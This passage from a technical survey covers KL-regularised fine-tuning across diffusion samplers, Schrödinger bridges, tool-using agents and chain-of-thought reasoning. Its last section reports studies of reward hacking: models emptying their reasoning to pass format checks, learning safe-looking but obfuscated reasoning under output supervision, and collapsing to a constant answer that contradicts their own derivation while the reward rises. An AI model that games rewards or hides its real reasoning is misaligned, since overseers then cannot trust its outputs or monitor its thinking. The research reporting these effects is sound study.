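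Guo and colleagues argue that training without the early noise converges much faster. On SiT-XL/2, a model that generates images of a given class, fine-tuning raised the ImageReward score from −0.66 to 0.19 with the full-length deterministic version and to −0.08 with the stochastic one. Each update took 83.8 seconds in both versions. The deterministic version lost its advantage when they carried the reward gradient back through only the last 10 of the 50 steps. Both versions then scored higher, 0.45 for the deterministic and 0.49 for the stochastic, and an update took about 47 seconds.

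Most of the time saved per update therefore comes from shortening the backward pass, not from removing the noise. On FLUX.2-Klein, a larger text-to-image model, using only the last step cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds. But this shortcut can bring the starting-point bias back. If training changes only the steps after some time s, then X_s acts as a new fixed start, and training can no longer make promising values of X_s more likely. In the memoryless Gaussian example with a linear reward, changing only the steps after t = 0.8 would move the mean by only 6% of the intended amount. A real network shares its weights across all times, so training on the last steps can also change the earlier ones, though nothing ensures that it changes them correctly.

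Even without the exact tilt, the deterministic method kept more of the reference model's variety than methods that optimise the reward directly. On FLUX.2-Klein, Guo and colleagues' version with a sixth-power penalty and a one-step backward pass reached an HPS v2 score of 0.470, close to the 0.466 of ReFL, a direct method. Its coverage of the reference model's range of images was 0.139, compared with 0.047 for ReFL. A quadratic penalty raised coverage to 0.376 but lowered the HPS v2 score to 0.413. Guo and colleagues did not run memoryless Adjoint Matching on this model, so it's unclear how much coverage a method that aims for the exact tilt would keep at the same reward.

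## What if the start and output distributions are both prescribed?

Suppose fine-tuning must keep the reference model's start distribution and produce exactly the reward tilt. Erwin Schrödinger posed this kind of problem in 1931, asking which process with the required start and output distributions is closest to a reference process. The solution, a Schrödinger bridge, multiplies each reference trajectory's probability by one factor that depends on its start and another that depends on its output. The bridge removes the starting-point bias without requiring a memoryless process, but it changes more of what follows each start.

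### Schrödinger's problem

*Minimizing Relative Entropy of Path Measures under Marginal Constraints* (Baradat and Léonard, 2020) describes the physical question behind the problem. Many independent particles move at random in a box. They would be expected to be evenly spread at every time, but an observer measures an uneven density at the start and another at the end. This is possible but very unlikely, and Schrödinger wanted to know what the particles most probably did in between. With many particles, the answer is the process closest in KL to ordinary random motion among those with the two observed densities.

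Write μ for the required start distribution and ν for the required output distribution. The problem is to minimise KL(Q‖P) subject to Q_0 = μ and Q_T = ν. Splitting the trajectory KL at both ends gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_0T‖P_0T) + E_Q[KL(Q(·|X_0, X_T)‖P(·|X_0, X_T))],

where Q_0T and P_0T are the joint distributions of start and output. The constraints affect only the first term. The solution therefore keeps the reference model's bridge between each pair of endpoints, which makes the second term zero. What remains is a problem about pairs of starts and outputs, as Léonard (2013), in *A Survey of the Schrödinger Problem*, explains.

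The solution normally has the form

Q̂(τ) = f(x_0) g(y) P(τ).

To see why this form is optimal, suppose that Q̂ has the required distributions at both ends, and compare it with any other process Q that also has them. Taking logarithms and averaging over Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q̂) + E_μ[log f(X_0)] + E_ν[log g(X_T)].

The last two terms are the same for every candidate, because all candidates have the same distributions at the ends. The trajectory KL is therefore smallest when Q equals Q̂. The functions f and g have to satisfy two equations, which Léonard calls the Schrödinger system:

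f(x) E_P[g(X_T) | X_0 = x] = μ(x)/P_0(x),

g(y) E_P[f(X_0) | X_T = y] = ν(y)/P_T(y).

Each function depends on the other, so there is usually no explicit formula for either.

A solution requires at least one joint distribution that has the prescribed start and output distributions and a finite KL from P_0T. Sometimes none exists. In the earlier example, only start a leads to good landscapes, and the reward tilt makes 72% of outputs good landscapes. If only half of all runs must begin from a, at most half of outputs can be good landscapes, so no reweighting of the reference model can reach 72%.

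The product form can also fail when a solution exists. Suppose that start b never leads to a good output, and a developer wants half the runs to begin from a and half the outputs to be good. Then every run from a must produce a good output, and every run from b must produce a bad one. The probability of going from a to a bad output must therefore be zero, but f(a) and g(bad) must both be positive because runs from a to good outputs and from b to bad outputs do occur. Baradat and Léonard exclude such cases with an irreducibility condition, which roughly means that the reference process can get from any start to any output. Gaussian noise throughout the process is normally enough to satisfy this condition.

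### Fixed-start fine-tuning is a half bridge

The fixed-start optimum has the same product form, with g = exp(r/β) and f = 1/Z(x_0). *Discrete Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents both formulas together for processes that jump between discrete states. In fixed-start fine-tuning, f preserves the start distribution, but g comes directly from the reward and is not adjusted to produce a particular output distribution.

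A half bridge is the process closest to a given process among those with a prescribed distribution at one end. The free-start optimum Q* is the half bridge obtained from the reference model by prescribing the reward-tilted output distribution. It keeps the reference model's distribution over paths given each output. The fixed-start optimum Q_F is the half bridge obtained from Q* by prescribing the original start distribution. It keeps Q*'s distribution over paths given each start, but its output distribution is no longer the reward-tilted one.

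In the two-start example, where good outputs follow a 90% of the time and b 10% of the time, the reward tilt makes 80% of outputs good. To reach 80% with both starts kept at 50%, set g = 1 for bad outputs and solve for its value on good ones:

½ × 0.9g/(0.9g + 0.1) + ½ × 0.1g/(0.1g + 0.9) = 0.8.

This simplifies to 3g² − 41g − 12 = 0, whose positive solution is about 13.95. Good outputs then have probability 12.56/12.66 = 0.992 from a and 1.395/2.295 = 0.608 from b. The KL from the reference model is 0.077 nats for runs from a and 0.771 for runs from b, for an average of 0.424. Most of the KL comes from b, because the model has to produce good outputs often from b and the reference model rarely does.

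| | Free starts | Fixed starts, reward alone | Both ends prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on good outputs | 4 | 4 | 13.95 |
| Runs that begin from a | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| Good outputs overall | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Good outputs from b | 30.8% | 30.8% | 60.8% |
| Good outputs that came from a | 90% | 76% | 62% |
| Trajectory KL | 0.193 | 0.102 | 0.424 |

The free-start optimum and the Schrödinger bridge have the same output distribution, so both have an output KL of 0.193 nats. The other 0.231 nats in the last column come entirely from the change in the distribution of starts given each output.

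### What survives, and why translation needs it

If μ is the reference model's start distribution and ν is the reward tilt, the Schrödinger bridge preserves the start distribution, the distribution of paths between given endpoints, and the relative frequency of outputs with equal rewards. Léonard also proves that if each next step of the reference process depends only on the current state, the same is true of the bridge, so an ordinary step-by-step generator can represent it.

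The Schrödinger bridge can change the probability of each output from a given start, but it preserves the odds ratio between starts. In the example, the chance of a good output from b rises from 10% to 61%. In the reference model, the odds of a good output are 9 to 1 from a and 1 to 9 from b, a ratio of 81. At the solution, the odds are about 125.6 to 1 and 1.55 to 1. Their ratio is still 81 because the factor f cancels in the odds for each start, and g cancels in the ratio between starts.

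If the reference process is memoryless, this ratio is 1 for every pair of starts and every pair of outputs, and it stays 1, so the start and the output remain independent, as Proposition 3.1 of *Efficient Generative Modeling beyond Memoryless Diffusion via Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Matching* states. With a memoryless reference, a model that translates photographs of men into photographs of women would return a random photograph of a woman whatever the input, but users want the new picture to resemble the old one, perhaps in its pose and background.

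Translation models often use Brownian motion, which is random movement, as their reference process. With moderate noise, this motion rarely goes far, so the Schrödinger bridge favours outputs close to the start. Léonard shows that as the noise goes to zero, the solution approaches optimal transport, which pairs starts with outputs to minimise the average squared distance between them. If the model works directly on pixels, "close" means close in pixel values. The objective has no separate term for pose or identity, so it preserves them only to the extent that changing them would change many pixels.

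The link can also help when the start is noise. *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Matching* first learns a process that turns images into noise while adding less noise than an ordinary diffusion model, so each image is linked to particular noise values. It then trains the generator on these pairs. The resulting paths are straighter. The first stage needs about 20 steps per path, compared with 100–200 in earlier Schrödinger-bridge methods.

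### Adding a corrector to the reward

The second equation of the Schrödinger system shows how to change the reward so that fixed-start fine-tuning produces the reward tilt. If ν is the tilt, then up to a constant

β log g(y) = r(y) − β log c(y), with c(y) = E_P[f(X_0) | X_T = y].

The extra term, −β log c(y), is a corrector. Fixed-start fine-tuning produces too few of the outputs that come mostly from promising starts, and the corrector raises their reward because f is small for those starts. In the example, c is 0.115 for good outputs and 0.400 for bad ones, so the corrector favours good outputs by a factor of about 3.49 and raises their multiplier from 4 to 13.95.

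With only two kinds of output, a smaller β would have the same effect, but in general it would not, because outputs with equal rewards can need different corrections. Suppose nine in ten of the good outputs from a are landscapes and the rest are portraits, while the proportions are reversed for b. Good landscapes and good portraits still have the same reward, and exp(r/β) is 4 for both. Producing the reward tilt with fixed starts would require multipliers of about 73 for good landscapes and 7 for good portraits. No value of β can produce both, because outputs with equal rewards always get equal multipliers.

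The corrector depends on f, which depends on g, which depends on the corrector. The usual solution is to alternate between the two half bridges by setting the output distribution to ν, resetting the start distribution to μ, and repeating. This is iterative proportional fitting, or Sinkhorn's algorithm. In the two-start example, the first round gives the ordinary fixed-start optimum, with 64% good outputs. The odds of a good output are then 1.78 instead of the required 4, so the next round multiplies g by 4/1.78.

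| Round | Multiplier on good outputs | Good outputs after resetting the starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 64.0% |
| 2 | 8.99 | 74.4% |
| 3 | 12.39 | 78.5% |
| 4 | 13.56 | 79.6% |
| 5 | 13.86 | 79.9% |

### Learning the corrector from samples

A table can hold f and g in this example, but not for images or molecules. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler*, use two neural networks instead, one for the control and one for the corrector. Their goal is to sample molecular shapes from a Boltzmann distribution, in which a shape with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E). They have a formula or a model for E, but no samples to train on. Their reference process is Brownian motion from a start distribution of their choice. Each round has two stages:

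1. Train the control with Adjoint Matching, using the gradient of the energy plus the current corrector at the end of each trajectory.
2. Generate pairs of starts and outputs with the new control. Then train the corrector to predict, from the output alone, the gradient of log P(X_T|X_0) with respect to the output.

For Brownian motion with total variance s², the gradient in the second stage is (X_0 − X_T)/s². The best prediction for an output y is therefore the average of X_0 − X_T over paths that end at y, divided by s². The corrector has to learn only the average start of those paths. The network learns the gradient of log[P_T(y) c(y)] instead of log c(y) alone because the energy describes the target distribution directly, not relative to the reference process.

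Liu and colleagues prove that the first stage solves the half bridge with the start distribution fixed, and the second solves the half bridge with the output distribution fixed. Alternating between them is therefore iterative proportional fitting, which converges to the Schrödinger bridge if every stage reaches its critical point. In practice, networks reach these points only approximately, and the theorem does not cover how the errors build up over the rounds.

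In one test, the researchers generated stable shapes for molecules outside the training set and measured how many of the known shapes the model recovered. Adjoint Sampling, an earlier memoryless method that starts every run from the same point, recovered 56.8% on one test set. The new method recovered 73.0% with Gaussian starts and 74.1% with starts designed for molecules, so most of the improvement came without the specialised start distribution. On alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that is a common benchmark, the method found the common shapes but missed a few rare ones. Liu and colleagues consider this a general weakness of control-based samplers and suggest that importance weighting could help.

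### Tilting a trained translation model

Kholkin and colleagues adapt the idea to fine-tuning. Their method, Tilted Schrödinger Bridge Matching (September 2026), tilts a trained Schrödinger bridge toward a reward while keeping the bridge's source distribution. For example, the bridge could be a model that translates photographs, and the reward could be a score for smiling.

The reference process can be either the original Brownian motion or the trained translator. Kholkin and colleagues prove that both give the same solution. The translator's path distribution is the Brownian one multiplied by a function of the start and a function of the output. Because the start and output distributions are fixed, these functions change the KL of every candidate by the same constant, so the same candidate is closest under either reference.

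Fine-tuning therefore needs only a small change to the trained translator. At the end of each trajectory, the method uses the gradient of the reward minus the new corrector plus the translator's old one. The old corrector comes from a second network that runs the process backward, which translators of this kind usually include. The method therefore doesn't need the probability of any output photograph or more samples from the original output distribution. The new corrector starts equal to the old one, so the first round is ordinary fixed-start fine-tuning. Kholkin and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge to the exact solution if the updates are exact, the reward is differentiable and bounded above, and some technical conditions hold.

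The method was first tested on a two-dimensional problem with a known target. The output distribution had four clusters of equal weight, and the reward changed the weights to 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Fine-tuning reduced the total variation distance from this target from 0.354 to 0.117. A baseline that drew 64 outputs per start and selected one according to its reward reached 0.298. With unlimited draws, this baseline would sample from the fixed-start optimum, so part of its error is probably the starting-point bias. The average distance between start and output was 2.18 for the new method, close to an estimate of 2.30 for the exact solution, which suggests that the method also learned roughly the right pairing of starts and outputs.

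The next test translated coloured handwritten 2s into 3s, with rewards for thin strokes, thick strokes or red ink. The stroke rewards mostly preserved the source digit's colour, and the red-ink reward mostly preserved its thickness. For the red-ink reward, the researchers also ran a version that never updated the corrector, and it improved much more slowly with the same amount of training for the control. This fits the prediction that fixed-start fine-tuning moves the outputs too little, although the comparison doesn't show whether the cause was a worse optimum or slower progress toward it.

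The face experiments used three prompts, with ImageReward as the training reward. The table shows averages for "elderly woman" over 1,024 source photographs. PickScore is a preference model not used in training, CLIP-IQA estimates how natural an image looks, and LPIPS measures the perceptual difference between source and output. Gradient guidance steers the frozen translator with the reward gradient at every step, and the table gives results for its strongest setting. The particle method runs four candidates per photograph and favours those with higher predicted rewards.

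| Method | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIP-IQA | LPIPS from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original translator | −1.50 | 18.16 | 0.595 | 0.298 |
| Tilted Schrödinger Bridge Matching | −0.02 | 18.82 | 0.634 | 0.302 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.22 | 18.33 | 0.462 | 0.381 |
| Particle method | −1.28 | 18.18 | 0.593 | 0.300 |

Guidance scored higher on the reward it optimised but lower on the independent preference model, and it left visible artifacts. The fine-tuned translator had the best PickScore for all three prompts and stayed almost as close to the source photographs in LPIPS as the original translator. But its mean squared pixel difference from the source rose from 0.168 to 0.188 for this prompt. CLIP-IQA also fell from 0.595 to 0.351 with a prompt for heavy makeup, and adding glasses with thick frames worked only partly.

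These scores show that the method can raise a reward and keep much of the source image, but only the two-dimensional test could check whether its outputs follow the exact reward tilt. Training on faces took 13 hours on two GPUs. Translating a photograph then took about 1.5 seconds, the same as before fine-tuning, compared with about 7.1 seconds for gradient guidance.

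## What happens when prompts or environments supply part of the trajectory?

A language model doesn't control which prompt a user sends or what a search engine returns during a task. The prompt is fixed before the model starts generating, so the optimal policy reweights the reference distribution by reward separately for each prompt. Random replies later in the trajectory have a larger effect, because they can give the trajectory and output penalties different optima. Even at the trajectory penalty's optimum, they can change the relative probabilities of the trajectories that lead to each output.

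### One tilt per prompt

With a prompt x as the start, the fixed-start optimum for responses y is

Q*(y|x) = P(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the prompt's starting value.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues contrast image generators with language models because language models have no initial noise to bias their outputs. A language model does start from a prompt, but when given a hard question, it should answer that question rather than shift probability toward easier ones.

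Because Z(x) is separate for each prompt, adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't affect the fine-tuned model; only score differences between responses to the same prompt do. For example, a reward model that gives high scores to all responses to poetry prompts and low scores to all responses to coding prompts doesn't push the fine-tuned model toward poetry.

The separate normalisers also make training harder. The methods Zhang considers, which fit a whole response's log ratio to its reward, need a constant for each prompt that can't be estimated from a single response. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing several responses to each prompt. *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) trains a research agent with a version of GRPO that also divides the reward differences by their standard deviation within the group. Apart from clipping, this has the same effect as multiplying β by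 that standard deviation. With a right-or-wrong reward, the multiplier is 0.5 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 99% of the time, so the penalty is effectively five times weaker on the easier prompt.

### When the prompts are only seeds

A developer may need only the responses, for example when building a dataset of maths problems by sending the model random seed prompts and then discarding the prompts. The distribution of the pooled responses is not the reward tilt of the reference model's pooled distribution. This result is derived from the fixed-start formula, not from an experiment.

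Suppose half the seeds specify arithmetic and half specify geometry. The reference model writes a solvable problem 80% of the time for arithmetic and 20% for geometry. If exp(r/β) is 4 for solvable problems and 1 for the rest, the normalisers are 3.4 for arithmetic and 1.6 for geometry.

| | Reference model | Separate tilt for each prompt | Tilt of the pooled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic prompts | 50% | 50% | 68% |
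| Solvable problems | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Arithmetic among solvable problems | 80% | 65% | 80% |

A developer could get the last column without any training by pooling the reference model's responses and keeping every solvable problem and a quarter of the others. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty and then sampling gives the middle column, although the reference model, reward and β are the same. The middle column may be preferable because it contains more solvable geometry problems. To get the last column from the fine-tuned model, a developer can draw each seed in proportion to its original probability times Z(x), which here makes 68% of the seeds arithmetic.

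### Random replies inside the trajectory

An agent alternates between writing messages and reading replies from tools or users. Write s for the history so far, a for the model's next message and o for the reply. The environment responds to the same history and message with the same probabilities p(o|s, a), whichever model wrote the message. These factors therefore cancel in the ratio of Q to P, and the trajectory KL contains only the model's own choices:

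KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[Σ KL(Q(·|s)‖P(·|s))], summing over the model's turns.

To find the optimum, work backward. Let V(s) be the best achievable objective from s, divided by β. The value of sending message a is

W(s, a) = Σ p(o|s, a) V(s, a, o), summing over replies.

This is a plain average, because the model can't change the reply probabilities. For the final message, W is r/β. The model's own choice is then a one-step tilt with W as the reward:

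V(s) = log Σ P(a|s) exp(W(s, a)), summing over messages,

Q*(a|s) = P(a|s) exp(W(s, a) − V(s)).

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives this recursion for models that write code and read the results. The same structure appears in robot control, where physics determines the next state. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) penalises only the actions and takes a plain average over the next physical state.

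The earlier rule for h averaged exp(V) at every step, while an environment step averages V itself. If the history and the message fully determine each reply, there is nothing to average, so the two rules agree. A random prompt is also an environment step, taken before the model's first turn.

### A sure reward or a coin toss

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to choose a sure r/β of 1 or a fair coin flip that gives an r/β of 0 or 2. If the coin's odds are fixed, W is 1 for both choices, so the fine-tuned model still chooses the flip 50% of the time.

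Tilting whole trajectories gives a different answer. The sure reward has a weight of 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36. The winning and losing tosses have weights of 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85 and 0.25, which add up to about 2.10. Dividing 2.10 by the total weight of 3.46 gives the gamble a probability of 61%, and the toss wins in 88% of those cases.

| | Coin fixed | Whole trajectory tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Model gambles | 50% | 61% |
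| Assumed chance that the coin lands well | 50% | 88% |
| Objective under that assumption, in units of β | 1 | 1.24 |
| Objective with a fair coin, in units of β | 1 | 0.98 |

The loss is small here because both choices have the same average reward. If the losing toss had a reward of −100 instead of 0, the whole-trajectory tilt would still give the gamble a 58% probability, since exp(−100) is almost zero. With the coin's probabilities held fixed, W for the gamble would be −49, and the model would almost never choose it.

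### Why tilting the environment assumes luck

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains where this mistake comes from. Control as inference extends the Bayesian view of the reward tilt to a sequence of actions by conditioning the trajectory on every step being optimal.

The conditioning gives the right policy in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it also changes the probabilities of the initial state and of the environment's responses. The value of an action becomes the log of an average of exp(V), which one excellent outcome can dominate even if other likely outcomes are terrible. Levine describes the resulting policies as risk-seeking, because they are computed as if the agent had some control over the environment that it doesn't have.

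The 88% is correct as an inference about the past. Someone who learns that a gambler did well should conclude that the coin probably landed in the gambler's favor. But the gambler can't use that conclusion to influence the next toss. Levine corrects this by holding the environment and the initial state at their true probabilities and fitting only the action probabilities. This is still variational inference, but with a restricted fitted distribution, and it leads to the recursion with plain averages.

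When β is large, tilting the environment has roughly the same effect as adding Var(r)/(2β) to the expected reward of a final gamble, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward across the gamble's outcomes. The mistake therefore matters most when the penalty is weak or the reward varies widely.

The noise in a diffusion model is also random, but the exact optimum averages exp(V) over it because the sampler generates the noise and fine-tuning can shift the distribution of each step.

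### How a random environment changes the routes

Suppose an agent can look up an answer in either of two databases, and the reference model picks each half the time. The first always returns the answer, but the second is offline half the time. Let r/β be 2 for a correct answer and 0 for no answer, and let the output be only the final result. W is then 2 for the first database and 1 for the second.

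| | Reference model | Trajectory penalty | Output penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the reliable database | 50% | 73% | 91% |
| Correct answers | 75% | 87% | 96% |
| Correct answers from the reliable database | 67% | 84% | 95% |

With the output penalty, the agent reaches the reward tilt and answers correctly 96% of the time, compared with 87% under the trajectory penalty. To match the tilt while keeping the reference model's 2:1 ratio of routes to a correct answer, the agent would have to make the second database work more often. It can only change which database it picks, and the trajectory penalty counts that change in full. In the coin example, the tilt is unreachable under either penalty because no policy can make the coin land well 88% of the time.

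The general formula for the trajectory penalty's optimum is

Q*(τ) = P(τ) exp(r(y)/β − V(x) − L(τ)),

where V(x) = log Z(x) if there are no random replies after the prompt. L(τ) is the total luck in the trajectory, which is the sum of V(s, a, o) − W(s, a) over the environment's replies. A success through the unreliable database has a luck of 1, so its probability falls by a factor of e relative to a success through the reliable one. Trajectories with the same prompt, output and luck keep their relative frequencies.

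The trajectory KL is still an upper bound on the KL between the two models' distributions over any outcome in the environment, such as whether an answer is correct or a file is deleted.

### Log ratios leave out luck

Taking logarithms in the formula for Q* shows that the log ratios of the model's messages add up to r/β − V(x) − L(τ). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, treating β times the log ratio as the reward. For two responses to the same prompt, V(x) cancels but the luck term L(τ) doesn't. Xiong and colleagues show that the DPO loss is therefore biased when it is extended to whole agent trajectories with random replies.

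The bias can be large. Suppose β = 1, a losing toss pays −100, and the preference labels follow the standard model, in which the log odds of preferring one trajectory to another equal the difference in their rewards. A winning gamble then beats the sure reward 73% of the time and a losing one almost never does, so gambles win about 37% of the comparisons. DPO would train the policy to gamble about 37% of the time, when the correct share is almost zero.

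Xiong and colleagues trained on maths problems with a code interpreter, where the history determines the interpreter's output, so the luck term is zero. One 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.5% to 83.9%. For random replies, they suggest learning a value function to estimate the luck term, but leave this to future work. Zhang derives a different update that remains valid when tool outputs are random. Its target for each token uses the expected reward if the checkpoint that generated the data continued from there, not V. As a result, the token targets generally don't combine into the reward tilt of the whole response.

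Leaving out luck can also be useful. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, prove that at the optimum, β times the log ratio of an action equals its advantage, which is β(W − V) in the notation above. The same gamble therefore gets the same score whether it wins or loses. They score agents' steps using log ratios between public models and their reference models, and on several agent benchmarks they report better results than with confidence measures or trained reward models.

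The proof requires the model to be at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Oh and colleagues extend the argument to training without an explicit penalty by assuming that every probability ratio to the reference model stays near 1. But clipping usually limits the ratio between the model and a recent checkpoint, so many small updates can add up to a large change from the original reference model.

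### Which tokens does the penalty cover?

In theory, the penalty should cover the tokens the model generates and not the text it is given. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that writes search queries as it reasons. The method excludes retrieved text from the reward part of the loss and, when training with GRPO, from the KL term. The retrieved text stays in the context, so the penalty compares the trained and reference models' next-token probabilities after the same passages.

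Without this exclusion, the software would compute log ratios for text that neither model wrote. If the reference model gives a retrieved sentence a probability of 1% and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.5%, the log ratio is −0.69. Adding this to the total would lower the measured penalty because the fine-tuned model had become worse at predicting web pages.

Hussain and colleagues train an agent that first plans its searches and then writes a report. The KL penalty covers the tokens in the reasoning, the plans, the requests for web pages and the written report. It excludes system prompts, user inputs, search results, fetched pages and lists of citations. They train the planner first, with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and then the writer, with 0.005. During the second stage, the plans are part of the writer's input, so the writer's penalty doesn't cover them even though a model wrote them.

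*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) also combines a KL penalty with a loss that excludes retrieved text. *MaskSearch* (2025) excludes retrieved tokens but drops the KL penalty to stabilise the generation of long reasoning. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains separate agents for reasoning and tool use, drops the penalty to simplify training and reports comparable performance. It cites earlier work suggesting that a model trained without the penalty adapts more freely to a custom response format.

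## What is preserved of a model's reasoning, as opposed to its answers?

A KL penalty on the whole trajectory preserves the reference model's distribution of reasoning traces for each answer if the reward scores only the answer and training reaches the exact optimum. Even then, it doesn't preserve how strongly the answer depends on the reasoning. A penalty on the answer alone lets the traces change. Real training often doesn't meet these conditions, and experiments have found that reasoning can become vaguer, shorter or less connected to the answer.

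### Which traces accompany each answer

Write z for the reasoning trace and y for the answer to a given question. If the reward depends only on y, the earlier equivalence result applies with the trace as the path, so the optimum under a trajectory penalty has

Q*(z|y) = P(z|y).

If 10% of the reference model's correct answers come with faulty reasoning, then 10% of the fine-tuned model's correct answers do too, whatever the value of β.

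In the earlier two-start example, let start a stand for sound reasoning, start b for faulty reasoning, and a good output for a correct answer. The model writes its own traces, so fine-tuning can make sound reasoning more common. The table shows the optimum for two values of exp(r/β) for a correct answer; for a wrong answer, exp(r/β) is always 1.

| | Reference model | exp(r/β) = 4 | exp(r/β) = 1,000 |
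|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 80% | 99.9% |
| Sound reasoning | 50% | 74% | 89.9% |
| Faulty reasoning among correct answers | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Correct answers after sound reasoning | 90% | 97.3% | 99.99% |
| Correct answers after faulty reasoning | 10% | 30.8% | 99.1% |

Faulty reasoning becomes rarer because it usually leads to wrong answers, but its share never falls below 10%. The last two rows also converge. With a weak penalty, the model almost always answers correctly even after faulty reasoning, so the trace has little effect on the answer. But if the trace always determines the answer, for example by stating it, the probabilities of answers given traces can't change, and fine-tuning can only change how often the model writes each trace.

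The formula also limits how much the average trace length can change. For a given question, the average length after fine-tuning lies between the reference model's averages for its correct and wrong answers. If those averages are 400 and 600 tokens, the new average can't be 5,000. So a model whose traces grow to many times their original length is usually far from this optimum.

### Penalising only the answer

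A penalty on the output KL would not increase if a model replaced all its reasoning with a single stock sentence, or with gibberish, as long as its answers kept the same distribution.

Developers can't easily compute this KL, so they might instead apply the usual token penalty to the answer tokens alone. That gives a different quantity,

E_{z∼Q}[KL(Q(·|z)‖P(·|z))],

which compares the two models' answers after the same trace. Changing the traces is then free, even if it changes the answers. The optimum uses only the traces after which the reference model's average of exp(r/β) is highest. In the example with exp(r/β) = 4, the model would always reason soundly and would answer correctly 97.3% of the time. The measured penalty would be 0.04 nats, although the output KL would be 0.57. This penalty therefore preserves neither the reference model's traces nor its distribution of answers.

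### Rewards that depend on the trace

The equivalence result no longer holds if the reward also depends on the trace, and even a small bonus can matter. With β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.05 for short traces multiplies their probability relative to long traces with the same answer by exp(5), or about 150.

Format and length rewards are common examples. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that sometimes left its reasoning section empty, which still passed the format check. When the researchers added a length reward, some responses just repeated the markers for reasoning and answers. A reward model that scores the whole response can similarly reward reasoning that looks careful, whether or not it is.

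Hiding the trace from the reward model doesn't fully solve this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. The same network writes both, so an update aimed at the answer can change the trace. Training to the exact optimum would undo changes that don't help the reward, but a run may stop before then.

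### Is it cheaper to change only the answer?

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that a token-by-token KL penalty favours changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone. They study training without an answer key, in which a model answers each question several times and earns a reward for agreeing with the most common answer. They note in Lemma 4 that a change at any token adds to the penalty. Since the answer is much shorter than the reasoning, they conclude that the model can gain reward for a smaller penalty by changing only the answer.

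The KL depends on how much the token probabilities change, not on how many tokens there are. A model can change one early choice, such as which method to try, and then continue exactly as the reference model would after that choice. The rest of the trace will be different, but it adds nothing to the KL.

The two-start example shows that changing only the answer can require more trajectory KL than any other option. The table gives the smallest trajectory KL needed to raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 80%.

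| What fine-tuning can change | Sound reasoning | Trajectory KL |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and answers | 74% | 0.193 |
| Only how often each kind of trace occurs | 87.5% | 0.316 |
| Only the answers given each trace | 50% | 0.424 |

In the minimum-KL case, about 0.12 nats come from the trace and 0.07 from the answer. Allowing the traces to change can't raise this minimum, because the model could always leave them as they were. Changing only the answer reaches the same minimum only if the reference model's average of exp(r/β) is the same after every trace, which means the reasoning doesn't help to predict the reward.

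The difference can be larger when an answer contradicts the reasoning. Suppose the reference model reaches the answer 1 in 2% of its runs, through reasoning that supports it. After any other reasoning, it writes 1 once in 10,000 times. Making every answer 1 would require a KL divergence of about 3.9 nats if the reasoning could also change, and about 9.0 nats if it could not.

Lemma 4 therefore needs further assumptions, some of which appear elsewhere in the paper. It compares changing the answer with collapsing the entire reasoning sequence, not with making some existing traces more common. This comparison assumes that a collapsed trace incurs at least a fixed penalty at a constant fraction of its tokens, an assumption that a later lemma states explicitly. The wider argument also assumes a majority-voting reward, a KL penalty too weak to dominate the reward, and answer biases shared across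 questions, so that making "1" more likely on one question makes it more likely on all of them.

The paper's experiments show a collapse of this kind. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on 7,500 maths problems with majority voting. By the end, it answered "1" to almost every problem, although only about 2.4% of the correct answers were 1. Accuracy on the training samples fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. In one case, a model correctly derived −5/3 and then answered 1.

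They also found that KL rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. This doesn't establish that changing the answer incurred a smaller KL penalty than changing the reasoning. In the example above, if the trace had 500 tokens and the answer had 5, the average KL per token would be about 60 times higher for the answer, even at the exact optimum.

A better explanation is that the penalty was too weak to matter much. At the β = 0.005 used in the experiments, the hypothetical KL values of 3.9 and 9.0 nats would reduce the objective by only about 0.02 and 0.045, compared with a reward of 1 for matching the majority. Which change comes first then depends mainly on which is easier to learn. Ye and colleagues support this explanation by showing that excluding the answer tokens from the reward part of the update prevented the collapse. Giving those tokens a quarter of the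 usual weight also kept training stable, but giving them three quarters led to a rapid collapse.

### Do outcome rewards keep the reasoning relevant?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure two properties of a trace. The first, causal importance, is how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k that it gives its original answer. They compare this with the probability p_T after the full trace:

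CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summing over token positions k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, and here it compares two yes-or-no distributions. A score near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason.

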